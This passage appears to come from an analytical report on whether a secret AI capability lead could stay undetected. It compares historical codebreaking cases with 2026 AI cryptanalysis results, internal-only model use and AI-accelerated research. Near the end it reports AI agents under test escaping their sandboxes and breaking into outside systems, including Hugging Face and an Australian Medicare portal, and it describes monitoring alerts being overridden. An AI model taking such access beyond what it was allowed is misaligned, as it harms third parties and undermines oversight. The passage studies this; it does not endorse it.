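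The attacker starts with two messages that differ in a known way and gets the target's machine to encipher both. Before each S-box, DES combines message digits with key digits by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are the message digits and *k* the key digits, the difference between the two inputs is

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

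and the key has dropped out. The attacker can therefore trace a likely path for the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. If the enciphered messages differ as the path predicts, he can start to deduce the key.

The designers chose tables that make every such path improbable. On the attacker's best path, the difference behaves as predicted through two rounds of DES with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. This has to happen six times in a row to cover 12 of the 16 rounds, and the probability of that is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The attacker therefore needs to have roughly that many chosen messages, over 1,000 terabytes, enciphered on a machine that holds the target's key, and no one could do that unnoticed.

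After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet about the design criteria. Publishing them would have given away an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and with it some of the American lead. But the secret left a trace in the cipher's tables, the S-boxes. At a workshop in September 1976, participants objected that these were not random. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the designer's reply that security required this, and that some of his criteria coincided with classified ones. The people in the room thus learned that the government knew something unpublished about building ciphers.

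They could not tell whether that knowledge had made DES stronger or weaker. One participant found no weakness but thought the structure might resemble one that hid a trap door, a secret way in for the designers. Most accepted that the aim was to strengthen the cipher. Martin Hellman and his colleagues worked out several of the criteria from the tables that year, but the attack behind them was not published openly.

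Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991), they pointed to the crucial role of the unpublished design rules. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), reports that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker. Designers who knew nothing of the attack would have been very lucky to choose that structure. Shortly before the book went to press, Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that his team had known about the attack all along. He refused to say whether it was the strongest attack his team had known.

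The tables also contain a hint of what the designers did not know. Mitsuru Matsui later found linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than the differential attack and no chosen messages. Coppersmith writes that a stricter rule would have given more protection against this attack, but that as far as he recalls, the criteria did not include it. The IBM team had probably not foreseen Matsui's attack, though the NSA could have known of it and said nothing.

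It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the NSA. *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's history of the cipher, says that the NSA recommended several changes and that the changes to the S-boxes made DES stronger. Coppersmith describes the defence as IBM's work. The NSA also had other motives. An internal NSA history quoted on the cr.yp.to blog shows that the agency asked whether a standard could resist everything except a massive search and still leave the NSA some way in. Critics suspected the S-boxes, which were sound, but they were right to complain about the 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that could find a DES key in a few days.

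Protecting oneself against a secret attack can reveal the secret in other ways too. A reader of Schneier's 2013 essay suggested that the first sign of a breakthrough at the NSA would be an order telling other departments to stop using a particular cipher.

### A forged certificate

Flame was a spying program that researchers found in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It recorded keystrokes, screens, Skype conversations and sound from microphones. It spread through local networks disguised as a Windows security update, which required a certificate with Microsoft's digital signature.

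To sign a file, a computer runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short string of digits called a hash, and then signs the hash. MD5, an old hash function, produces hashes of 128 binary digits. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. Anyone who finds one can get a signature on one file and attach it to the other.

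Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced the first MD5 collisions in 2004. Stevens and others then developed a more dangerous version, the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker chooses two different texts and adds calculated, random-looking blocks to each until their hashes match. The makers of Flame did this with two certificates. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless-looking one, then copied the signature to the other, which Windows accepted as authority to sign updates.

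This method preserved the evidence. The forgers could not remove the calculated blocks from the certificate, because changing a single digit would have changed the hash and invalidated the signature. They also could not keep the certificate to themselves, because each target's computer had to check it.

No one has found the harmless certificate, but Stevens could detect the attack without it. Only a few kinds of difference between two files are useful in attacking MD5. His program takes each block of the file it has, assumes one of these differences and works out what the matching block in the missing file would have been. It then checks whether the two calculations end in the same value. It tries 222 combinations, and a block that was not part of an attack would pass by accident with a probability of only about 222 in 2¹²⁸. In 0.03 seconds it found four blocks from a collision attack in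 Flame's certificate. It also reconstructed the path of the differences through those blocks, and that path matched no published attack.

CWI's announcement said that the new attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis." Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later rebuilt much of the method from the same certificate. They estimated that the attack required 2^49.3 MD5 calculations, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is about 27 times as much computation as the attack that Stevens and others published in 2009 requires when limited to the same number of blocks. The makers clearly knew a lot of cryptanalysis, but parts of their method were worse than what was publicly available. They could have used a free toolkit released in 2009 without revealing anything about their own methods.

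Outsiders thus learned from one forged file that somebody had an unpublished technique, and roughly how good it was. They also got a clue to the makers' computing power. An anonymous reviewer of the reconstruction pointed out that anyone able to perform about 2⁶⁵ calculations in reasonable time could have found a collision without a clever attack. The certificate did not identify the makers, but the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

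### Traces nobody read

How visible an advance is depends more on its use than on its field. Differential cryptanalysis left no trace while IBM only knew about it. Using it to protect DES left a pattern in a public table, and using it to attack DES would have meant pushing trillions of messages through the target's own machine. Flame's collision attack also relied on tracking differences, and its makers had to put the result on every computer they wanted to infect. The objection is therefore wrong insofar as it rests on codebreaking being a silent field and AI a noisy one. But the analogy is also weaker, because its best examples come from one quiet use of codebreaking, and someone with an AI lead may want to use that lead very differently.

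A defender of the objection can reply that most of the value still came from listening. The trick with the water plant settled the meaning of one code word, while intercepts supplied nearly everything else the Americans knew about the attack on Midway. Once Crypto AG's machines were in place, the NSA only had to collect the traffic. At times in the 1980s, according to the Washington Post, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the agency decoded. On this view, the active steps were rare and took little effort compared with the years of reading that they made possible.

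That answer is good for the older cases but less convincing for recent ones. In 2013 Schneier thought the NSA put most of its effort into software bugs, badly designed products and companies that handed over keys, because the mathematics was the strongest part of any system. The agency's budget that year partly supports him. It included more than $250 million for covertly influencing commercial products and otherwise making them exploitable, over half as much as it set aside for research and technology. As ciphers have improved, reading them has depended more on tampering with products beforehand.

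Secret cryptanalysis can leave traces without being discovered. On 7 June 1942, the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plans before Midway, but there is no known evidence that the Japanese noticed. The S-boxes were in print for about 15 years before an outsider could explain them. Flame operated for at least two years and possibly five, probably because its makers chose their targets carefully. Argentina and the critics of Dual EC suspected correctly, but Argentina accepted a false explanation and the critics could not prove their case.

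However, a trace in a file or a published standard may still be there when people learn how to detect it. An agency that records messages it cannot yet read hopes to read them later with better methods, and its targets can keep old certificates and tables to examine in the same way. Stevens wrote his detection program in 2008, before the validity period of Flame's forged certificate began in February 2010. From then on, anyone who obtained that certificate and thought to run the program could have exposed the forgery.

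## Which uses of AI can stay silent

The objection that an AI capability gives its owner nothing until he deploys it, and that others will notice when he does, depends on what "deploy" means. It can mean running the model at all, using it on the outside world, or offering it to customers. Customers can see what a product does, and the victims of a cyberattack may at least see that someone has attacked them. But if a model only takes in and produces files on its builder's computers, outsiders can observe little apart from the data centre's electricity use.

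Companies already run models this way on a large scale. According to Acharya and Delaney, Google had a coding assistant in 2025 that only its own engineers could use. They expect companies to keep more of these tools to themselves as the tools get better at research, because selling them would speed up competitors too. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks step by step. Anthropic supplied that figure, which appears in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

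### Intelligence, software, plans and proofs

An intelligence agency could give a model the intercepts, satellite photographs and shipping records it already holds, and get back translations, summaries and guesses about what an adversary is planning. Hut 3 did similar work by hand at Bletchley. The adversary has already sent the messages and cannot tell how closely anyone is reading them. Only the agency's staff would know about the work, plus the company that runs the model if the agency rents it.

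A model might also work out secrets that nobody has intercepted. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets about the physical world. AI might infer a cabinet's discussion from patterns in open information, and it might rediscover a secret algorithm as academics rediscovered GCHQ's. They think an adversary might find it essentially impossible to detect such work in a small data centre. This is a possibility rather than a finding, and an inference is harder to check than a decrypt. A reconstruction of a cabinet meeting can be plausible but wrong, and the agency would need a spy or an intercept to check it.

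Software flaws are easier to confirm in private. The agency gives the model a copy of a program the adversary uses, and the model returns flaws and code that exploits them. If the code breaks into the agency's copy, it will probably break into the adversary's. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most advanced models, could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its staff tried. The software's maker would notice nothing as long as the model stayed inside the test machine, though AI agents did not always do so in 2026. The risk of exposure comes when someone acts on the findings. An attacker has to enter someone else's computer, and a defender who sends every user a repair reveals the flaw's location to anyone who compares the old and new versions.

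In planning, the model uses maps and data on supplies and the positions of forces to produce a course of action. Pruet and colleagues measure a planner by how many successive decisions ahead it can reliably judge the consequences. Suppose a supply route looks attractive for seven decisions and fails at the eighth. An opponent who can look only six decisions ahead will take the route, while one who can look eight ahead will avoid it. A small improvement in planning can therefore make a whole class of operations possible at once. Outsiders might notice nothing before the plan went into effect, and even then they would see ships or troops moving, not the model that chose the moves. A defeated commander might credit a clever opponent. However, the planner can test the plan only in simulation until the real enemy responds.

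Mathematics needs even less contact with the world, since the problem is usually public and the output is a proof. But most famous problems have few practical uses, so a discoverer gains more from announcing a solution than from hiding it. Companies have announced results even from models they had not released. Checking a result can also expose it. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than real ones. A computer can check some proofs, but others need human experts, and the best experts may work outside the organization that wants to keep the secret. A secret result is worth most in cryptanalysis, the branch of mathematics where AI could do the same work as the codebreakers.

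### Codebreaking by AI

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a conference talk, distinguishes two ways of using AI against ciphers. In machine-learning cryptanalysis, researchers train a network directly on samples of messages, their enciphered versions or keys, then use it to recover a key. In what the talk calls AI cryptanalysis, they give a language model the cipher's design and use it to look for a mathematical weakness. Ciphers in common use have published designs, so the second method requires nothing from the target.

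On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had found in this way. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) describes the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May NIST had advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition.

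HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The secret key *B* is a set of short arrows between points. The public key *Q* records the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who finds another set of arrows with the same lengths and angles can sign in the owner's name.

The attack relies on a symmetry, τ, which replaces a basic number ζ in HAWK's arithmetic with −ζ. Applying it to the secret key gives τ(*B*), and the matrix

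*V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*)

records how the two differ. Although *V* comes from the secret key, it satisfies equations that anyone can write down from *Q*. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the old one, and *V* is one of its shortest arrows. An attacker who finds *V* can work back to a usable key.

A standard estimate is that finding the shortest arrow in β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. For HAWK-512, one of the two sizes intended for real use, the designers expected an attacker to need β = 452. The new attack needs β = 257, which cuts the exponent for one search from about 132 to 75. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the whole attack takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰, after accounting for repeated searches and the detailed operation count of each. For HAWK-1024, the total falls from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸².

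That much computation is still far out of reach, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. They recovered keys for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours on one server, but HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offer as a challenge. Anthropic's claim that the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength fits the paper's less rigorous estimates, about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷, better than its proven limits, which reduce the exponents by 28% and 37%. Even so, Cryptography Engineering says the result very probably ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard.

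The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. AES-128 scrambles a message in 10 rounds, but the attack works only on a seven-round version. The best earlier method had to guess one of 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other savings Anthropic puts the overall gain at 200 to 800 times. Cryptography Engineering calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts whether all of it is real, because the attack would take about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, too many for anyone to run.

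Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. The HAWK attack took 60 hours of work, directed by a researcher who was not a lattice expert. Outsiders could not have noticed any of this. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners, so at least four weeks passed between the first disclosure and the public one. The company also says it has a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, which outsiders would not otherwise know about. It says it will publish the details after more study.

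Yet an attack that AI discovers in secret may still not be usable passively, and neither of the two published attacks would let an attacker silently read anyone's messages. Breaking HAWK lets an attacker forge signatures, but a forger has to show the forgery to someone. It would be harder to detect than Flame's, since a recovered key produces signatures that pass HAWK's normal check without the calculated blocks that gave Flame away. But the key's owner could still come across a document he had never signed. The AES attack requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages (about 4 × 10³¹) of the attacker's choosing, which would be impossible even with the target's help.

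Other results suggest that the models' abilities are real but uneven. Academics and Anthropic built *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which has 191 tasks drawn mostly from NIST competitions. The models solved most of the easier tasks, but many of those involved attacks that researchers had already published. The test included a scheme called AIMer as a control. An efficient attack on AIMer appeared after the models' training data ended, and no model reproduced it. On the harder tasks, though, the models found a previously unreported way to recover the full key of a cipher called SpoC. In June 2026, Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that AI "isn't advancing cryptography." By the end of July, in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, he called the new results early but "definitely something to watch."

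### Could a general break stay secret?

A break of public-key encryption would be far more useful to an eavesdropper, who could then recover the agreed key from a recording and read the rest of the conversation without sending anything. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026) argues that AI might achieve such a break and that the public might never find out.

The argument starts from how few mathematical problems make public-key encryption possible. Designers of ordinary ciphers can scramble a message in many ways, but public-key encryption needs an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo without a secret. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Minicrypt, where ordinary ciphers and digital signatures work but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public. Nobody has proved that we don't live in that world. Cryptography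 Engineering also describes public-key systems as more exposed than ordinary ciphers, because too few people have studied the underlying problems for anyone to be certain of them.

The AI Frontiers article gives reasons why AI might find the missing attacks. An attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, which gives developers a clear signal for training a model, and they can weaken a cipher to set exercises of any difficulty. AI could also add a great deal of labour to a small field. The main archive for cryptography papers received only about 2,300 submissions in 2025. The article also notes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such breaks secret, and says a company that found one might be "sworn to secrecy".

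Much of this holds up. The discoverer could confirm the break on keys he generated himself, without consulting an outside expert or contacting a target. He could apply it to traffic recorded years earlier. He could also expect it to stay useful for a long time, since NIST estimates that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. A government that replaced RSA to protect its own messages would attract less suspicion, because organisations everywhere are already replacing it with systems meant to resist quantum computers. But if every public-key system were weak, that replacement would not help. The government would have to hand out keys in person or through a trusted intermediary, which might well make other governments suspicious.

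The bigger difficulty is that somebody else may find the same break. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in *HAWK* that a suitable symmetry would at least halve the scheme's security in bits, so Mythos Preview only had to find the symmetry. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Two Anthropic models independently found the same attack on SpoC. This is weaker evidence than the HAWK case, because models from one company may tend to find the same attacks, but both cases suggest that when one model can find a break, others will soon be able to find it too.

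A break is less likely to stay secret when more groups are able to find it. As an invented example, suppose five other groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding the break and publishing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for one year and about 21% for three. If 50 groups have models good enough to try, the chance for one year is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The calculation treats the groups as independent, although they read the same papers and use similar models. It also leaves out other agencies that might find the break and keep it secret.

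Anthropic's openness in July is only weak evidence against a future cover-up. Its attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. The company asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people rely on, and says governments, academics and industry need to help answer. A secret break of public-key encryption is therefore plausible, particularly for a state whose models are well ahead of everyone else's. Keeping the break secret for 30 years, as Britain did with Ultra, would be much harder if models that could repeat it became widely available.

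### From knowledge to power

A defender of the objection can accept all these silent uses but reply that they produce only knowledge, and that the owner usually has to act to gain power from it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might help to discover a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, and that sensors made from it might detect a submarine's metal hull. The discovery could happen unseen, but the owner would then have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across the sea. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom they interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

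The reply is right about most uses, but it applies to decrypts as well, as Bletchley found in 1940. The difference is how large and unusual the act has to be. A decrypt can lead a convoy to change course, which convoys do all the time. An AI that finds a supply shortage in old intercepts supports equally ordinary decisions, whereas a new sensor network needs factories and ships. Some knowledge is also useful because it leads people not to act, as when an officer with access to Ultra called off the raid on Lessay. A government that learns from a model that its own plan would fail can drop the plan without outsiders knowing it existed.

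### Research that builds on itself

Using AI to improve AI may be an exception. The model takes in the company's code, experiments and research notes, and produces better code and new training methods for its successor. The owner's capability grows without any action towards a rival. GCHQ never benefited this way from public-key cryptography. Bletchley benefited a little, because breaking a simple cipher could supply cribs (known or guessed plaintext) for a harder one, but that process needed a steady flow of German messages.

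In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, organised into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. No work reached AL5.

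The ratings deserve some caution because one Claude model was grading the work of other Claude models. But outsiders had no figures of their own to use instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can measure what models do but not how much they speed up AI development. If the company had published nothing, a rival would have had to guess the size of that effect.

Newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results of METR's 5 November report. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed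 most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to use employees' estimates of their own productivity as a measure of progress.

METR learned this because Anthropic invited it in, and a company that wanted to hide its acceleration could have kept METR out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledging that outsiders find it difficult to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data but redacted a lot from the published report, partly to avoid giving others a roadmap.

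If Anthropic advanced at 1.9 times the old rate while a rival that started level with it continued at the old rate, Anthropic would be ahead by 0.9 years of progress at the old rate after one year, and by 1.8 after two. Across METR's confidence interval, the lead after one year would range from 0.5 to 1.8 years. The lead would be smaller if the rival also used AI to speed up its research, as OpenAI intends to. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so many researchers still have to know what is going on.

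Money limits how long a company can continue in this way. By 2025 the cost of training a leading model was approaching $1 billion, according to Acharya and Delaney, and an unreleased model brings in no sales. METR found that the acceleration came from unreleased models, including one that finished training in July 2026 and two that followed by October, so a company can hold back its best models for a few months while it sells older ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to show progress. A state could pay for the work without customers or investors, and might continue for years if its rivals did not catch up. The state would still have to use the model for something other than research before its lead changed anything outside its own laboratories.

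## What outputs and effects tell outsiders

When a government or company uses a secret model on the outside world, its rivals may discover the model. Before they can learn of the lead from an effect, someone has to notice the effect, trace it to whoever caused it, recognise that AI was involved and judge how capable that AI is. A mistake at any of these steps can keep the lead secret.

### From an effect to a warning

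If a state uses a secret model to break into a rival's ministry, the ministry may never notice. If it does, it may blame a criminal gang or the wrong country. If it names the right country, it may assume skilled people did the work, since states have employed hackers for decades. Even if it recognises that AI was used, it may think the attackers rented a commercial model. The German navy made this kind of mistake when it blamed agents and radar, rather than codebreaking, for the convoys it missed.

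Capability is particularly hard to judge from an effect, because the effect shows only the minimum that an AI can do. The break-in proves that the attackers' AI could carry it out, but the same AI might also be able to do things that no public model can. Flame's forged certificate contained clues to how good its makers' method was, whereas a stolen file has the same contents regardless of what copied it.

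Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. If investigators have an even chance of getting each of the four steps right, one operation exposes the lead with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of *n* operations exposes it is

1 − (15/16)ⁿ

which passes 50% at the eleventh operation. Real investigations are not so independent. A defector who names the culprit may also describe the model, while an analyst who doubts that AI could do the job may make the same mistake every time. Still, a secret model that its owner uses once a year is much safer than one that he uses every week.

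### What a released model gives away

Outsiders have a much easier task when the owner sells access to the model. They know who made it, can test it however they like, and may also learn something from its answers about how the owner built it.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and is rewarded for the good ones, making whatever led to them more likely. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. But it withheld the details of the training and showed users only a summary of the model's steps. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full steps.

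Rivals could therefore measure how much long reasoning helped, but they could not see how OpenAI rewarded the model. Some researchers guessed that a second model graded each step, or that the system searched a tree of possible next steps, as a chess program does.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which are the numbers needed to run it, along with a paper on its method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models on the WeirdML test.

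DeepSeek's method was simpler than many of the guesses. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company took its existing language model and gave it problems, such as mathematics questions, whose answers a computer could check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem. If attempt *i* earned a reward *r*ᵢ, the training strengthened or weakened the reasoning behind it according to

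*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody had to write example reasoning for R1-Zero to imitate. Its accuracy on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. DeepSeek wrote that it had also tried a grader that scored each step and a tree search, without success.

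DeepSeek had worked out a good part of this on its own. It had published the group comparison in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote after R1 appeared that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method, also without tree search, in the same month as R1. DeepSeek could infer from o1 mainly that the approach would work with enough computing power.

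How much DeepSeek copied is in dispute. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might include AI-written text. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, which at least left rivals less to copy. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges.

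Distillation requires access to the model, so deploying a model only internally prevents it unless someone steals the model's answers. Other developers can still discover the same methods independently. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, its existence and abilities would have stayed hidden for longer, but DeepSeek already had one of the main ingredients of the method and might have reached it a little later.

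### How quickly others catch up

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The difference is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

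The lag varies with what the tests measure. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that some companies that host open models run them badly, which makes the models look worse than they are and overstates the gap.

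None of these figures measures how long a secret lead would last, because they count the lag from the closed model's release. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and others match it four months after release, it has led for ten months, and outsiders could not test the model for the first six. The followers also had a product to examine and perhaps to distil. They could take much longer to match a model they had never heard of, but how long is unknown.

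The figures also leave out anything the followers are hiding. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said it was quite possible that the Chinese had very good models in private. He offered no evidence, but an index of available models could not disprove his claim. Axios reported in June 2026 that developers in China and Japan had closed in on the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies expected. If the agencies misjudged progress that led to public products, they have less reason to be confident about models that no outsider can test.

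### Proofs from models nobody could test

A company can also publish what a model produces while keeping the model itself. OpenAI has repeatedly done this with mathematics.

OpenAI released the model's proofs with its gold-medal result in July 2025. But The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or cost, and that experts questioned how far the result would carry over to other fields. The programmer Simon Willison quoted someone inside OpenAI as saying that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised even many OpenAI researchers.

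Seven months later, a group of mathematicians that included a Fields medallist set First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI released an internal model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one, so even a model's owner can overestimate it for a while.

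In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It had found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. By 1 August OpenAI had also published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that these ten results came from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, and that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each.

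He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. If the model solved ten problems out of 20, it succeeded half the time at a total cost of at most $40,000, but if it solved ten out of 1,000, it succeeded 1% of the time at a cost of up to $2 million. Outsiders would see the same ten proofs in both cases. They could check the proofs, but could not work out how likely the model was to solve the next hard problem.

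Astra came out more than a month after these results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (8 September 2026) reports that the model was released that week along with further results in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. People outside the group OpenAI had chosen could not test the model on their own problems until then.

Before each announcement, outsiders could suppose that OpenAI had something better than its products, but they could not know which problems it had solved. OpenAI decided when to tell them. A state that wanted to use such a proof openly could have a mathematician publish it under his own name. Readers would probably credit him with an excellent idea and not realize that an AI had produced the proof.

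### Accidents with known dates

In 2026, AI agents under test got into computers outside the companies testing them. The dates of these cases show how long each step from effect to warning took.

| Tested by | Systems reached | Date of the effect | Who noticed | Date of attribution | Date made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | About 18–20 July, by OpenAI | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
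| OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in an August review | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 24 September |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July, by Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google | Three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September |

Hugging Face, which runs a large library of AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had carried out an entire intrusion into its systems. The company detected the break-in with AI and used more AI to reconstruct it from over 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of days. It recognised that the intruder was an AI system before it knew who was responsible.

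Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test with reduced safeguards. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, which OpenAI later described as an internal-only prototype. Although Hugging Face had AI specialists and a detailed log of the attack, its first public account contained no hint that an unreleased model was involved.

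The agents' speed and independence made AI easier to recognise. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that both were new, while the individual moves were familiar. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to the Hugging Face analysis described by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Someone trying to hide an AI could make it work at a human pace and attempt less, but would give up part of its advantage.

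OpenAI itself had trouble noticing the break-in. In the Reuters report *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite people familiar with the investigation who said the company realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Staff found clues in internal logs over the following weekend. The two companies first discussed the break-in on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI said in a statement that its security team discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. Both accounts can be true if the team made the discovery that weekend. A spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

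Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. About two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company runs so many fast tests at once that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Outsiders have only the effects to study, so they will often miss activity that even the model's owner can miss.

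In the Australian case, the target does not seem to have noticed the intrusion. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the Medicare portal early on 19 June, local time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency read the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

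The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on 19 September. The government announced it publicly on 24 September, 97 days after it happened (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) adds that OpenAI had published six incident reports on 16 September, none of them about this intrusion. The company's rules put cases that affect third parties on a slower track, which may explain the omission.

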